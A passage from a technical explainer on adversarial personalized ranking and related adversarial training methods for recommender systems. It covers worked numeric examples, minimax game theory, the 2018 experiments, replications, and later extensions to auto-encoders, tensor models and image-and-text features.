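Δ_u = −ε(0.6, 0.8), Δ_i = −ε(0.6, 0.8), Δ_j = ε(0.6, 0.8).

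The user's vector shrinks to (1 − ε) times its original length. The two item vectors each move ε towards the other, so the difference between them shrinks to 1 − 2ε. The new margin is (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε).

| ε | Perturbed p_u | Perturbed q_i | Perturbed q_j | Margin | BPR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, 1.00) | (0.20, 0.20) | 1 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | (0.54, 0.72) | (0.74, 0.92) | (0.26, 0.28) | 0.72 | 0.397 |
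| 0.25 | (0.45, 0.60) | (0.65, 0.80) | (0.35, 0.40) | 0.375 | 0.523 |
| 0.5 | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.60) | (0.50, 0.60) | 0 | 0.693 |

At ε = 0.5, the two items have the same vector and the model can no longer tell them apart.

The fast gradient step relies on a linear approximation, which predicts a margin of 1 − 3ε. The true margin also contains the product Δ_u·(Δ_i − Δ_j). For this step the product is 2ε², which raises the margin and so helps the learner. At ε = 0.5, the approximation gives a margin of −0.5, but the true margin is 0.

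For budgets up to one third, the step is nevertheless the worst possible perturbation for this triplet. For larger budgets, the adversary does better by moving the vectors sideways. With ε = 0.5, it can turn the user's vector to about (0.14, 0.99) and the items' vectors to about (0.73, 0.50) and (0.27, 0.70). The margin is then −0.125, so the unchosen item scores higher, and the loss is 0.758. The gradient at Δ = 0 doesn't reflect this, because a sideways shift of the user's vector matters only in combination with a sideways shift of the items' vectors. A mirror-image perturbation, which turns the user's vector to about (0.91, 0.41), produces the same loss.

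Now let the learner respond. Take ε = 0.25, λ = 1 and η = 0.1, and leave out the L2 regularizer. The factor 1 − σ(m) is 0.269 at the original embeddings and 0.407 at the perturbed ones. For the user's vector, the gradient of the combined loss is

−0.269 × (0.6, 0.8) − 0.407 × (0.3, 0.4) ≈ −(0.284, 0.378),

where (0.3, 0.4) is the difference between the perturbed item vectors. The learner subtracts a tenth of this, so p_u becomes (0.628, 0.838). For q_i, the perturbed user vector (0.45, 0.60) takes the place of (0.3, 0.4), and the update gives (0.834, 1.046). The other item's vector moves equally far the opposite way, to (0.166, 0.154). The margin rises from 1 to 1.17. When the adversary attacks again with the same budget, the margin falls to 0.49, compared with 0.375 before the update.

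Ordinary BPR steps from the same starting point give a useful comparison.

| | Ordinary loss | Loss after an attack with ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.313 | 0.523 |
| One APR step, η = 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.478 |
| One BPR step, η = 0.1 | 0.292 | 0.501 |
| One BPR step, η = 0.2 | 0.271 | 0.478 |

On this triplet, the APR step gives the same result, to three decimals, as a BPR step with twice the learning rate. The perturbed loss moves the embeddings in almost the same direction as the ordinary loss, so it does little except lengthen the step.

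The two methods differ much more on a triplet the model already ranks well. Suppose the user's vector has length 2 and the difference between the items' vectors has length 2.5 in the same direction, which gives a margin of 5. The factor 1 − σ(m) is then only 0.0067, and BPR barely changes the embeddings. After a fast gradient step with ε = 0.5, the margin is 2.25 and the factor is 0.095, about 14 times larger. Anelli and colleagues found that most triplets soon become well ranked under BPR, so APR training usually begins with most triplets in this state. The perturbation gives the learner an error to correct again, but experiments are needed to determine whether correcting it improves recommendations.

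### What kind of game this is

In a simultaneous game, neither player knows what the other will do, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a sequential game, the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) classes adversarial training as sequential, because the first player picks a model and the second then picks the noise that hurts it most. APR fits this description because the adversary responds to the learner's current embeddings.

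The order of play can change the result, as a game with a single parameter shows. Let the loss be (θ + δ)², where the learner chooses θ and the adversary chooses δ between −0.5 and 0.5. If the learner moves first, its best choice is θ = 0, and the adversary can raise the loss to 0.25. If the adversary moves first, the learner can choose θ = −δ and reduce the loss to 0. If they move simultaneously, no pair of choices is stable, because the learner's best choice is always θ = −δ, and the adversary can then raise the loss by changing δ.

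The trouble arises because both players change the same quantity. The classical minimax theorem guarantees that the order of play makes no difference when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the learner's variable and concave (dome-shaped) in the adversary's. But a function of the sum θ + δ has the same curvature in both variables, so it can meet both conditions only if it has no curvature. The perturbed term in APR, L_BPR(Θ + Δ), is a function of this kind. Jin and colleagues use another, sin(x + y), to prove that even a smooth game may have no Nash equilibrium. In the image game, one player changes the weights and the other changes the pixels, but with deep networks the loss is not convex-concave there either.

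Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, observed the same obstacle with classifiers: minimax training is not straightforward when both steps act on the model's parameters. They derived an upper limit on how much bounded weight changes can alter the gap between two class scores, and used it to design a training loss that doesn't need the inner maximisation.

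The APR problem is neither convex for the learner nor concave for the adversary, as the worked triplet shows. Reversing the sign of every number in every embedding leaves all the scores unchanged, and the loss is still 0.313. Halfway between these two solutions, every embedding is zero and the loss is 0.693, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. For the adversary, the two mirror-image perturbations at ε = 0.5 each give a loss of 0.758, while the perturbation halfway between them gives only 0.640, which is impossible for a concave function. The tie also violates the condition in Danskin's theorem that there is a single worst perturbation.

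The learner's problem has a solution. Jin and colleagues show that a best first move, which they call a global minimax point, always exists if the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets. The adversary's ball is such a set. The embeddings have no fixed limit, but a positive L2 regularizer penalizes very long ones so heavily that the best solution must lie within a bounded region. Finding it is NP-hard in general for losses that are neither convex nor concave, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

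A more modest goal is a solution that is best among its neighbours. This is hard to define because a small move by the learner can force the adversary to make a larger one. Jin and colleagues proposed a definition, the local minimax point, and proved that under idealised conditions, if alternating gradient steps converge stably, they converge to such a point, apart from some degenerate cases. The steps may also cycle forever. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) develops the definition further and lets the two players' neighbourhoods differ in size. These results do not carry over directly to APR, whose adversary starts again from zero at every step and always moves the full distance ε.

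He and colleagues did not rely on any of this theory. They describe the players as taking turns until convergence, but in practice they tracked how well the model ranked a validation set of one held-out interaction per user, and stopped training when the ranking began to deteriorate. The resulting model is the one that recommends best on the validation data, and it may be some distance from any solution of the game.

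### What the learner leaves out of its update

Because the worst perturbation depends on Θ, the full derivative of the perturbed loss L has two parts:

dL/dΘ = ∂L/∂Θ + (∂L/∂Δ)(dΔ/dΘ).

APR uses only the first part. By Danskin's theorem, the second part is zero if Δ is the single worst perturbation, as it is in the worked triplet at ε = 0.25. If Δ only approximates the worst perturbation, the second part may not be zero.

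In *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021) restored the missing dependence of the adversary's steps on the model's parameters. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. Here the learner leads, and it differentiates through the adversary's gradient steps. The researchers tested this on language models by perturbing word embeddings. On English-to-Vietnamese translation, the method scored 32.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, compared with 31.6 for the best other adversarial method and 30.3 for ordinary training. On two other small translation datasets, it beat the best competing method by 0.8 and 1.3 points.

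The usual minimax formulation has the minimum on the outside, which already gives the learner the first move, as Jin and colleagues explain. Zuo and colleagues' claim that this formulation puts the two players on an equal footing is therefore doubtful. The equal footing comes from the alternating updates, in which the learner reacts to the last perturbation without anticipating the next. The experiments by Zuo and colleagues are good evidence that anticipation helps with text, but they did not test it on recommenders.

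### IRGAN, a different minimax game

A year before APR, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017) applied what they called a minimax game to recommendation in *IRGAN*. The two methods are easy to confuse because both train matrix factorization models "adversarially". IRGAN adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one model produces fake examples and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones.

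In IRGAN, the generator is a recommender that picks items for a user from the catalogue. The discriminator is a second recommender, with its own embeddings, which estimates the probability D(i|u) that item i is one that user u really chose. The objective is

min over θ, max over φ of Σ_u ( E_true[ln D(i|u)] + E_gen[ln(1 − D(i|u))] ),

where θ stands for the generator's parameters and φ for the discriminator's. E_true averages over items the user really chose, and E_gen over items the generator picked. The discriminator tries to give high probabilities to the first group and low ones to the second, while the generator tries to pick items that the discriminator will accept.

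The worked triplet can illustrate one round. Suppose the catalogue contains only items i and j, and both models score them 1.28 and 0.28. The generator turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials, so it picks i 73% of the time and j 27%. For each pick it receives a reward of ln(1 + eᶠ), where f is the discriminator's score. The reward is 1.53 for i and 0.84 for j, and averages 1.34 over the generator's picks. Because the reward for i is above average and the reward for j is below it, the generator learns to pick i more often. The discriminator then trains on the generator's picks as negative examples.

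The generator picks discrete items, so it cannot follow the gradient of the loss with respect to its choice. Wang and colleagues instead used a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that samples items and makes those with high rewards more likely to be picked. Discrete IDs posed the same problem for He and colleagues, who avoided it by perturbing the vectors that represent the IDs.

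The two adversaries have little else in common. APR's adversary has no parameters of its own. It is calculated anew at each training step, and the perturbation budget ε limits its strength. IRGAN's generator has no such budget, can pick any item in the catalogue, and is a usable recommender after training. In Wang and colleagues' recommendation experiments, adversarial training raised precision among the top five items by 14% over strong baselines.

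IRGAN also has an ideal outcome that APR lacks. If the true distribution of relevant items were known, the game would have a Nash equilibrium in which the generator reproduces that distribution and the discriminator does no better than chance, with D = 0.5 everywhere. In practice the distribution is unknown, and Wang and colleagues call convergence to such an equilibrium an open problem.

He and colleagues found IRGAN harder to train than APR. IRGAN needed careful tuning to avoid mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing the same few outputs, whereas APR needed only a starting point trained with BPR. IRGAN also takes more computation per step. The computation needed to sample from its generator grows with the catalogue, unless an approximation such as a hierarchical softmax reduces it. For a single triplet, APR's adversary needs only one extra gradient over three vectors, however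 many items there are.

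## The 2018 experiments and what epsilon controls

### Data and training

Xiangnan He and colleagues ran their experiments on Yelp reviews, Pinterest images and check-ins from Gowalla, a social network where people recorded the places they visited.

| | Users | Items | Interactions | Share of all user-item pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 25,677 | 25,815 | 730,790 | 0.11% |
| Pinterest | 55,187 | 9,916 | 1,500,809 | 0.27% |
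| Gowalla | 54,156 | 52,400 | 1,249,703 | 0.04% |

To test the models, the researchers held out each user's latest interaction, or a random one for Pinterest, whose data have no timestamps. People often return to the same restaurant or café, so they kept only the first record of each user-item pair to prevent a test item from also appearing in that user's training data.

The 2018 experiments evaluated the top 100 items because large recommenders often work in two stages. A simple model such as matrix factorization selects a few hundred candidates, and another model ranks them. In the first stage, whether a good item makes the list matters more than its position.

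The researchers pre-trained the 64-number embeddings with BPR for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They then continued training with APR and, separately, with BPR, so that extra training time could not explain any difference between the results.

### Attacking a model trained with BPR

He and colleagues first tested a trained BPR model for the weakness that APR is meant to fix. They computed a fast gradient step that increases the model's loss and used it to shift every embedding by a distance ε. There are too many triplets to include them all, so they paired each observed interaction with one sampled item. This gave a single perturbation Δ for the whole model, whereas APR training computes a new one for each batch. For comparison, they also shifted the embeddings by the same distance in random directions.

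On Gowalla at ε = 0.4, the random shifts lowered NDCG on the test items by 1.6% and the adversarial shifts lowered it by 21.2%. Much of the difference arises because a random direction in 64 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/8 with any given direction, so a random shift changes a score roughly an eighth as much as a shift along the gradient. Random shifts also raise about as many score margins as they lower.

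At ε = 1, the loss from adversarial perturbation on Gowalla was 55.4% according to the paper's text, but 53.0% according to one of its tables. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020) reports a loss of about 10% from random noise at the same ε.

Under the same attack, the model's accuracy on the training triplets, the share in which the chosen item outscores the other, fell by only 5.1%. On Pinterest at ε = 2, training accuracy fell by 10.1% and NDCG by 57.8% (55.7% in the table).

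He and colleagues took the damage as a sign of overfitting, but the contrast between the two measures is weak evidence for that. Accuracy compares a chosen item with one other item, whereas NDCG depends on the test item's rank among tens of thousands. An item that drops behind another 1% of Gowalla's catalogue falls 524 places, which would put it outside the top 100 even if it had ranked first. Detecting overfitting would require applying the same measure to training items and test items.

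It is also unclear when such a perturbation would occur in practice. Anelli and colleagues note that the experiment does not represent an intruder who edits the model. As an example of a natural cause, they say that parameters change when new users or products enter the system. Such updates are neither random nor chosen to do the most harm, so the damage from a real update of the same size probably lies between the random and adversarial figures.

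### The same attack after APR training

The researchers then attacked the models that had been trained further with APR at ε = 0.5 and λ = 1. The table gives the relative loss of NDCG.

| Data | Training | Attack at ε = 0.5 | Attack at ε = 1 | Attack at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | BPR | 26.3% | 53.0% | 78.0% |
| | APR | 2.9% | 13.2% | 29.2% |
| Yelp | BPR | 22.1% | 42.7% | 63.8% |
| | APR | 4.7% | 12.5% | 31.0% |
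| Pinterest | BPR | 9.5% | 25.1% | 55.7% |
| | APR | 2.6% | 7.2% | 23.4% |

On Gowalla, APR reduced the loss at ε = 0.5, the budget used in training, from 26.3% to 2.9%. The protection weakened gradually at larger budgets. At ε = 2, the APR model lost only slightly more than the BPR model had lost at 0.5.

Anelli and colleagues repeated this test on other data and measured NDCG over the top ten. At ε = 0.5, the loss in NDCG fell from 40% to 11% on LastFM, a set of music-listening records, and from 18% to 9% on ML-1M, a million film ratings from MovieLens. The effect is therefore reproducible, although weaker on the film data.

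In all these cases, the model was tested with the same one-step attack it had trained against. A model that passes such a test may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, resisted fast gradient examples but not a 20-step attack.

### Recommendation accuracy

He and colleagues cared more about the quality of the unperturbed model's recommendations. Training with BPR beyond the first 1,000 epochs brought little improvement, and on Pinterest HR began to fall while NDCG kept rising. Switching to APR raised both measures on all three datasets. The table compares the methods at K = 100. Its last column gives APR's average lead across all results at K = 50 and K = 100.

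| | Yelp HR | Yelp NDCG | Pinterest HR | Pinterest NDCG | Gowalla HR | Gowalla NDCG | APR's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.0742 | 0.0169 | 0.0485 | 0.0116 | 0.1560 | 0.0428 | 416% |
| BPR | 0.1721 | 0.0420 | 0.3403 | 0.0886 | 0.5072 | 0.1878 | 11.2% |
| CDAE | 0.1733 | 0.0405 | 0.3495 | 0.0873 | 0.5483 | 0.2007 | 9.5% |
| IRGAN | 0.1765 | 0.0465 | 0.3363 | 0.0904 | 0.5180 | 0.2019 | 5.9% |
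| NeuMF | 0.1817 | 0.0445 | 0.3526 | 0.0925 | 0.5642 | 0.2138 | 2.9% |
| APR | 0.1885 | 0.0465 | 0.3595 | 0.0938 | 0.5763 | 0.2212 | |

On Yelp, the rise in HR from 0.1721 to 0.1885 put the test item in the top 100 for about 420 more of the 25,677 users. The gain over BPR was largest on Gowalla, at 13.6% in HR and 17.8% in NDCG, and smallest on Pinterest, at about 6% in both. The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 16.8% for the NDCG gain on Gowalla and an NDCG of 0.0470 on Yelp, but they do not change the ranking of APR and BPR.

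CDAE and NeuMF are neural recommenders. CDAE learns to reconstruct a user's history from a corrupted copy, and NeuMF combines matrix factorization with a multi-layer network. APR's lead over NeuMF is small, but APR keeps the simpler model and changes only its training. IRGAN beat APR only in NDCG at K = 50 on Yelp (0.0361 against 0.0350) and tied with it at K = 100.

APR raised HR at every embedding length the researchers tried, from 4 to 64 numbers, and the gains were smaller for short embeddings. This fits their view of the perturbed loss as a regularizer, since a small model has less capacity to overfit and so needs less regularization. APR with 32 numbers per embedding beat BPR with 64 on all three datasets.

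He and colleagues applied random noise only to finished models and did not train a model on it. Their accuracy results therefore cannot separate the benefit of the worst-case direction from the benefit of perturbing the embeddings at all. Miyato and colleagues had included this useful control for text classifiers and found that training on random perturbations helped far less than adversarial training.

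### ε in a test and ε in training

These experiments use the budget ε in two ways. In an attack on a finished model, it sets the strength of the attack. In APR training, it sets how far the adversary moves the embeddings before each of the learner's steps, and the finished model contains no perturbation. The two values need not match. In the robustness table, every APR model was trained with ε = 0.5, and only the strength of the attack varied.

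A larger training budget can make the model better or worse, but a larger test budget can only make the worst case worse, because the larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one.

To find the best training budget, He and colleagues held λ at 1 and varied ε. With ε below 0.1, the results were close to those of BPR. They were best at about 0.5 and deteriorated sharply above 1. They report the sweep for Pinterest and Gowalla and describe the same trend for Yelp.

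They attributed the collapse to perturbations large enough to destroy what the model was learning. In the worked triplet, where the user's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the margin is 1, an adversary with ε = 1 swaps the two items' vectors. The perturbed loss then pulls the user's stored vector towards the item she did not choose with a factor of 0.5, while the ordinary loss pulls it towards the chosen item with a factor of 0.27. With λ = 1, the user's vector therefore moves the wrong way.

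### Why λ matters less

Unlike ε, the adversarial weight λ doesn't limit the size of the perturbation. He and colleagues fixed ε at 0.5 and varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000. Results improved gradually as λ rose to 1, then stayed level.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*, repeated the sweep on four datasets with embeddings of 128 numbers and the same ε. Results improved gradually up to a λ of about 100 and changed little after that. Dropping the ordinary BPR loss, which corresponds to an infinite λ, improved results slightly on all but the Yelp data, and the difference was not statistically significant.

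A likely reason is that the perturbed loss already supplies most of the update at λ = 1. In the earlier example of a triplet ranked with a margin of 5, it supplies about 90% of the update to the user's vector after an attack with ε = 0.5, and raising λ can increase that share only to 100%. The optimizer probably contributes too. He and colleagues used Adagrad, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its past gradients, so multiplying nearly all of the loss by 1,000 has much less effect than under plain gradient descent.

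The sample configuration for adversarial matrix factorization in the Elliot library sets ε to 0.1 and λ to 0.001. In the 2018 sweeps, settings that low gave results close to those of BPR. Someone who copies these values into a benchmark and finds no gain from APR may have tested little more than BPR.

### ε has no absolute meaning

Doubling every number in every embedding multiplies all the scores by four and leaves every ranking unchanged, but the same attack then does less harm. In the worked triplet before doubling, a fast gradient step with ε = 0.5 reduces the margin from 1 to 0. After doubling, the user's vector and the difference between the items both have length 2. The attack shortens the user's vector to 1.5 and the difference to 1, so the margin falls from 4 to 1.5, which is 37.5% of its value before the attack.

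| Embeddings multiplied by | Margin before the attack | Margin after, ε = 0.5 | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 10.5 | 65.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 85.5 | 85.5% |

Multiplying all the embeddings by a constant protects the rankings as much as dividing the adversary's budget by that constant. Whether an ε of 0.5 is large or small therefore depends on how long the vectors are. At that budget, the BPR model lost 9.5% of its NDCG on Pinterest and 26.3% on Gowalla. The loss may be smaller on Pinterest because that model is more stable or just because its vectors are longer.

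The recommended training value of 0.5 has the same limitation. It suited 64-dimensional embeddings after 1,000 epochs of BPR on these three datasets. A different number of dimensions, a stronger L2 regularizer or shorter pre-training could change the norms of the embedding vectors, and therefore the best ε.

He and colleagues found that APR increased the overall norm of the embeddings on Yelp and Gowalla, which weakens the effect of a fixed-length perturbation, whereas L2 regularization decreased the norm. They argued that APR must also have changed the embeddings in a more meaningful way, because recommendations improved and scaling alone is a trivial solution that cannot improve generalization.

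This answers the objection for accuracy but not for robustness. Rescaling a model's embeddings doesn't change its lists or its NDCG, but it does change the budget the model can withstand. Interpolating between the values in the robustness table shows that the APR model's loss at ε = 2 equals the BPR model's loss at a budget of about 0.55 on Gowalla, 0.7 on Yelp and 0.95 on Pinterest. So APR let the model withstand a budget two to four times as large, but multiplying the BPR model's embeddings by the same factor would have achieved that without changing its recommendations.

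Some of the protection is probably real, because APR also changed the rankings, but how much is uncertain. Attacking both models after rescaling their embeddings to the same average length would show this, but the paper does not report such a test. Some later methods reduce the ambiguity by setting the budget relative to the size of the weights, or by giving each user a separate budget based on the length of that user's vector.

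### Whether the accuracy gain survives replication

Several researchers have since rerun the comparison between APR and BPR on clean data, usually as a baseline for other work. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues did so in 2020, and an overlapping team, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, did so in 2021. Chen and colleagues reran it in 2023, and *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* reported another comparison in 2024.

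| Study | Data | Measure | BPR | APR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues | LastFM (music) | NDCG@10 | 0.2033 | 0.2421 | 19% |
| | ML-1M (films) | NDCG@10 | 0.0447 | 0.0462 | 3% |
| Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues | ML100K (films) | NDCG@50 | 0.1222 | 0.1260 | 3% |
| | Amazon (products) | NDCG@50 | 0.0656 | 0.0687 | 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | ML-1M (films) | NDCG@20 | 0.3387 | 0.3566 | 5% |
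| | Gowalla (places) | NDCG@20 | 0.1404 | 0.1524 | 9% |
| | Yelp2018 (businesses) | NDCG@20 | 0.0519 | 0.0571 | 10% |
| | Amazon-Book (books) | NDCG@20 | 0.0286 | 0.0329 | 15% |
| *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering* | Gowalla (places) | NDCG@20 | 0.0716 | 0.1065 | 49% |
| | Yelp2018 (businesses) | NDCG@20 | 0.0297 | 0.0320 | 8% |
| | MIND (news) | NDCG@20 | 0.0068 | 0.0068 | 0% |

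APR never did worse than BPR, so the original gain is unlikely to have been a fluke. The size of the gain is much less certain, and the largest gains come from comparisons with questionable baselines.

In the LastFM experiment, BPR had a fixed learning rate and no L2 regularization. Only early stopping could have limited overfitting, but training ran for a full 2,000 epochs, so any reasonable regularizer might have helped.

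The 49% gain on Gowalla also looks unreliable. In the same experiment, APR raised recall, the share of a user's test items that reach the top 20, by only 15%. The BPR baseline's NDCG rose by 14% when the experimenters added fake users designed by one of the attack methods. Fake users should not improve a well-trained recommender that much, so the clean baseline was probably far from its best.

Chen and colleagues report the result closest to the original. APR led BPR by an average of 10.5% across recall and NDCG at two list lengths on four datasets, with each score averaged over five runs. However, they describe fine-tuning APR's settings but not BPR's. APR also took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long per epoch, and a BPR user could use the extra time to search more widely for good settings.

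The gains were smallest in the 2021 rerun by Anelli and colleagues, where recall rose by about 2.5% on both datasets. They chose BPR's learning rate from three values, and this better tuning may explain the smaller gains, but so may the small size of the datasets, which have 100,000 and 77,328 ratings. APR still had an advantage, since they also searched 20 combinations of ε and λ for it and trained it for 100 epochs beyond BPR's 100.

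Tuning strongly affects how well recommenders perform. *A Thorough Performance Benchmarking on Lightweight Embedding-based Recommender Systems* (2024) cites an experiment by Shehzad and colleagues in which the worst of the well-tuned models beat the best of the untuned ones. Milogradskii and colleagues point out that the original BPR method has separate regularization strengths for users, chosen items and unchosen items. They also note that its inventors considered uniform sampling of the unchosen items a poor choice.

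He and colleagues tuned BPR more carefully than most researchers who repeated their experiment, but they describe only three learning rates and one L2 coefficient. None of the reruns compares APR with a BPR model tuned as thoroughly as that of Milogradskii and colleagues, which came close to the best current methods. Better tuning of BPR might therefore have closed part, perhaps most, of the 11.2% gap.

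## 2019 to 2021: stronger adversaries, other recommenders and more popularity bias

APR needs only a differentiable score, so researchers could apply it to almost any recommender. By 2021, Anelli and colleagues counted more than 15 papers that had built a new method on it. Most of these recommenders have several kinds of vectors and weights, so their designers had to decide which ones the adversary could shift, a choice that also changes what ε measures.

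### The weights of an auto-encoder

Yuan, Yao and Benatallah (2018), in *Adversarial Collaborative Auto-encoder for Top-N Recommendation*, applied the game to a small neural network. Its input is a user's whole record y_u, with a 1 for every item she chose and a 0 for every other item. The network compresses this record into a short vector, then expands that vector into a score for every item:

ŷ_u = f(W₂ h(W₁ y_u + p_u + b₁) + b₂).

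W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder weights, p_u is an embedding of the user, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and h and f are fixed functions. The loss is cross-entropy, computed for each item separately rather than for pairs of items.

Yuan and colleagues first attacked a trained network in four places. Before the attacks, its HR@5 on the ML-1M film ratings was 0.571. Adversarial noise on the encoder weights lowered this to 0.514, and on the decoder weights to 0.320, while random noise on either left it above 0.569. Noise on the user embedding or the compressed vector had almost no effect. The decoder is the part most like APR's item embeddings, because each row of W₂ is a vector for one item, and the item's score depends on the inner product of that row with the compressed vector. Changes to the encoder matter less because a sigmoid limits their effect.

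They then trained the network against noise on both weight matrices, each with its own adversarial weight λ. HR@5 rose by 4.9% on ML-1M and by 12.3% and 3.8% on two smaller film datasets, Ciao and FilmTrust. The network's lead over adversarial matrix factorization was smaller, at 1.9% on ML-1M and 0.4% on the other two.

The next table gives HR@5 for networks trained with different budgets, before and after an attack on the decoder with ε = 8.

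| Training budget | ML-1M, clean | ML-1M, attacked | Loss | FilmTrust, clean | FilmTrust, attacked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.571 | 0.415 | 27.3% | 0.813 | 0.669 | 17.7% |
| ε = 1 | 0.597 | 0.453 | 24.1% | 0.843 | 0.699 | 17.1% |
| ε = 7 | 0.585 | 0.537 | 8.2% | 0.820 | 0.729 | 11.1% |
| ε = 15 | 0.569 | 0.551 | 3.2% | 0.774 | 0.739 | 4.6% |

Recommendations were best at a budget that gave very little protection, and they were worse than with ordinary training at the budget that gave the most. Yuan and colleagues describe a prominent gain in robustness between budgets of 0 and 1, but in these figures most of the gain comes above 1. A budget of ε = 7 was a workable compromise, making both networks more accurate and more stable than the undefended ones.

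The formula applies ε to a whole weight matrix, so these budgets are not as large as they seem beside APR's 0.5. A perturbation of length 8 moves each row by only 0.13 if it is spread evenly over the 3,706 item rows of the ML-1M decoder.

Decoder noise did more damage than encoder noise, but training against it helped less. With ε = 5, training against decoder noise alone raised HR@5 on ML-1M to 0.586, compared with 0.599 for encoder noise alone.

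### User, item and tag vectors

Some recommenders also use context, such as time, place or the tags people attach to items. Chen and Li (2019), in *Adversarial Tensor Factorization for Context-Aware Recommendation*, predicted which tags a user would give an item. Their model uses tensor factorization, which extends matrix factorization to a three-way table of users, items and tags. Every user, item and tag has two vectors, and the score is the sum of three inner products: user with item, user with tag, and item with tag.

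The adversary may shift all of these vectors, each by a fast gradient step. Training uses the BPR loss to rank a tag the user applied to an item above one she did not. Both tags are scored for the same user and item, so the user-item product cancels out of the score difference, even if the adversary has shifted it. The adversary can therefore raise the loss only through the user-tag and item-tag products.

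On film and music data, the method had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, than three ordinary tensor methods. Chen and Li's poster does not report an attack on the trained model, so it is stronger evidence for better recommendations than for robustness. A follow-up, *Neural Tensor Model for Learning Multi-Aspect Factors in Recommender Systems* (Chen and Li, 2020), combined adversarial learning with a nonlinear tensor model. *Fast Convolutional Factorization Machine with Enhanced Robustness* describes a model that adds adversarial noise to a grid of computed feature interactions and improves on earlier models by about 8%.

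### Image features instead of parameters

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, returned to perturbing inputs. They started from Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking (VBPR), a recommender that also uses a picture of each item. Their version, Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), computes the score as

p_u·(q_i + E c_i).

A pre-trained image network supplies the feature vector c_i and does not change during training. The recommender learns a matrix E that converts c_i into a vector of the same length as the embeddings. The adversary adds a perturbation with an L2 norm of at most ε to each c_i, and does not perturb p_u, q_i or E.

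Tang and colleagues would have preferred to perturb the pixels, since tiny pixel changes were enough to reverse a ranking in their opening example. But making the image network more robust would have required retraining its many parameters on sparse interaction data, which takes far more computation and risks overfitting.

The move from parameters to features removes two weaknesses of APR. For one triplet, the worst perturbation lowers the score margin by exactly

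2ε‖Eᵀp_u‖,

because the user's vector stays fixed and the margin is linear in the two feature vectors. The fast gradient step finds this perturbation exactly, so further steps would not help the adversary. The model also can't protect itself just by growing. Doubling p_u, q_i and E multiplies the damage by four, but it multiplies the margin by four as well. To become more stable, the model has to change how much its scores depend on the picture.

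AMR raised HR@10 from 0.183 to 0.203 on a small Pinterest dataset and from 0.175 to 0.186 on Amazon women's products. Training VBPR further gave no such gain. About half the test items had no interactions in the training data, so the model could rank them only by their pictures. For these items on Pinterest, AMR improved HR@10 by 74%, compared with 6% for the others.

AMR also lost less accuracy under attack. With ε = 0.1, NDCG@10 on Amazon fell by 30.4% for VBPR and 5.3% for AMR. On Pinterest it fell by 11.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Tang and colleagues add that training with random perturbations works less well, but the experiment they cite applies random noise to an already trained VBPR model, not during training.

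The best training budget was 0.1 on Pinterest and 1 on Amazon. Both are in units of the image network's features, so neither is comparable with APR's 0.5. The adversarial weight λ mattered more than in APR. Accuracy fell significantly when λ rose above 1 on Pinterest or 0.1 on Amazon.

### Images and text together in 2026

A seller can alter a product's photograph or description, so feature perturbations correspond to a plausible attack on a trained recommender. *Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) trains recommenders to resist sellers who alter both to promote an item. Nobody knows in advance which item a seller will promote, so the paper's method, UAT-MC, perturbs the features of every item that appears in training. It sets ε to 10% of the length of each feature vector, so the relative budget doesn't depend on the features' scale.

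Xian and colleagues found that the users who respond most to a change in an item's picture often differ from those who respond most to a change in its text. The two perturbations can therefore pull the item in different directions. UAT-MC gives the adversary a second objective, the cosine similarity between the image and text gradients, to align the perturbations.

To test it, they promoted 100 unpopular items, one at a time, with a ten-step attack. The table shows the average share of users who would see the promoted item in their top 50, and how much the defence reduces accuracy on clean data. MMGCN is a graph-based recommender, and the datasets are three Amazon product categories.

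| Model and data | Before attack, no defence | After attack, no defence | After attack, UAT-MC | Change in Recall@10 | Change in NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, Baby | 0.667% | 4.143% | 1.544% | −5.4% | −6.3% |
| VBPR, Sports | 0.025% | 7.279% | 0.026% | −13.3% | −12.2% |
| VBPR, Clothing | 0.036% | 1.438% | 0.038% | −13.3% | −12.8% |
| MMGCN, Baby | 0.622% | 3.421% | 0.520% | −17.4% | −15.9% |
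| MMGCN, Sports | 0.024% | 0.581% | 0.041% | −17.7% | −16.0% |
| MMGCN, Clothing | 0.014% | 9.134% | 0.032% | −7.5% | −6.5% |

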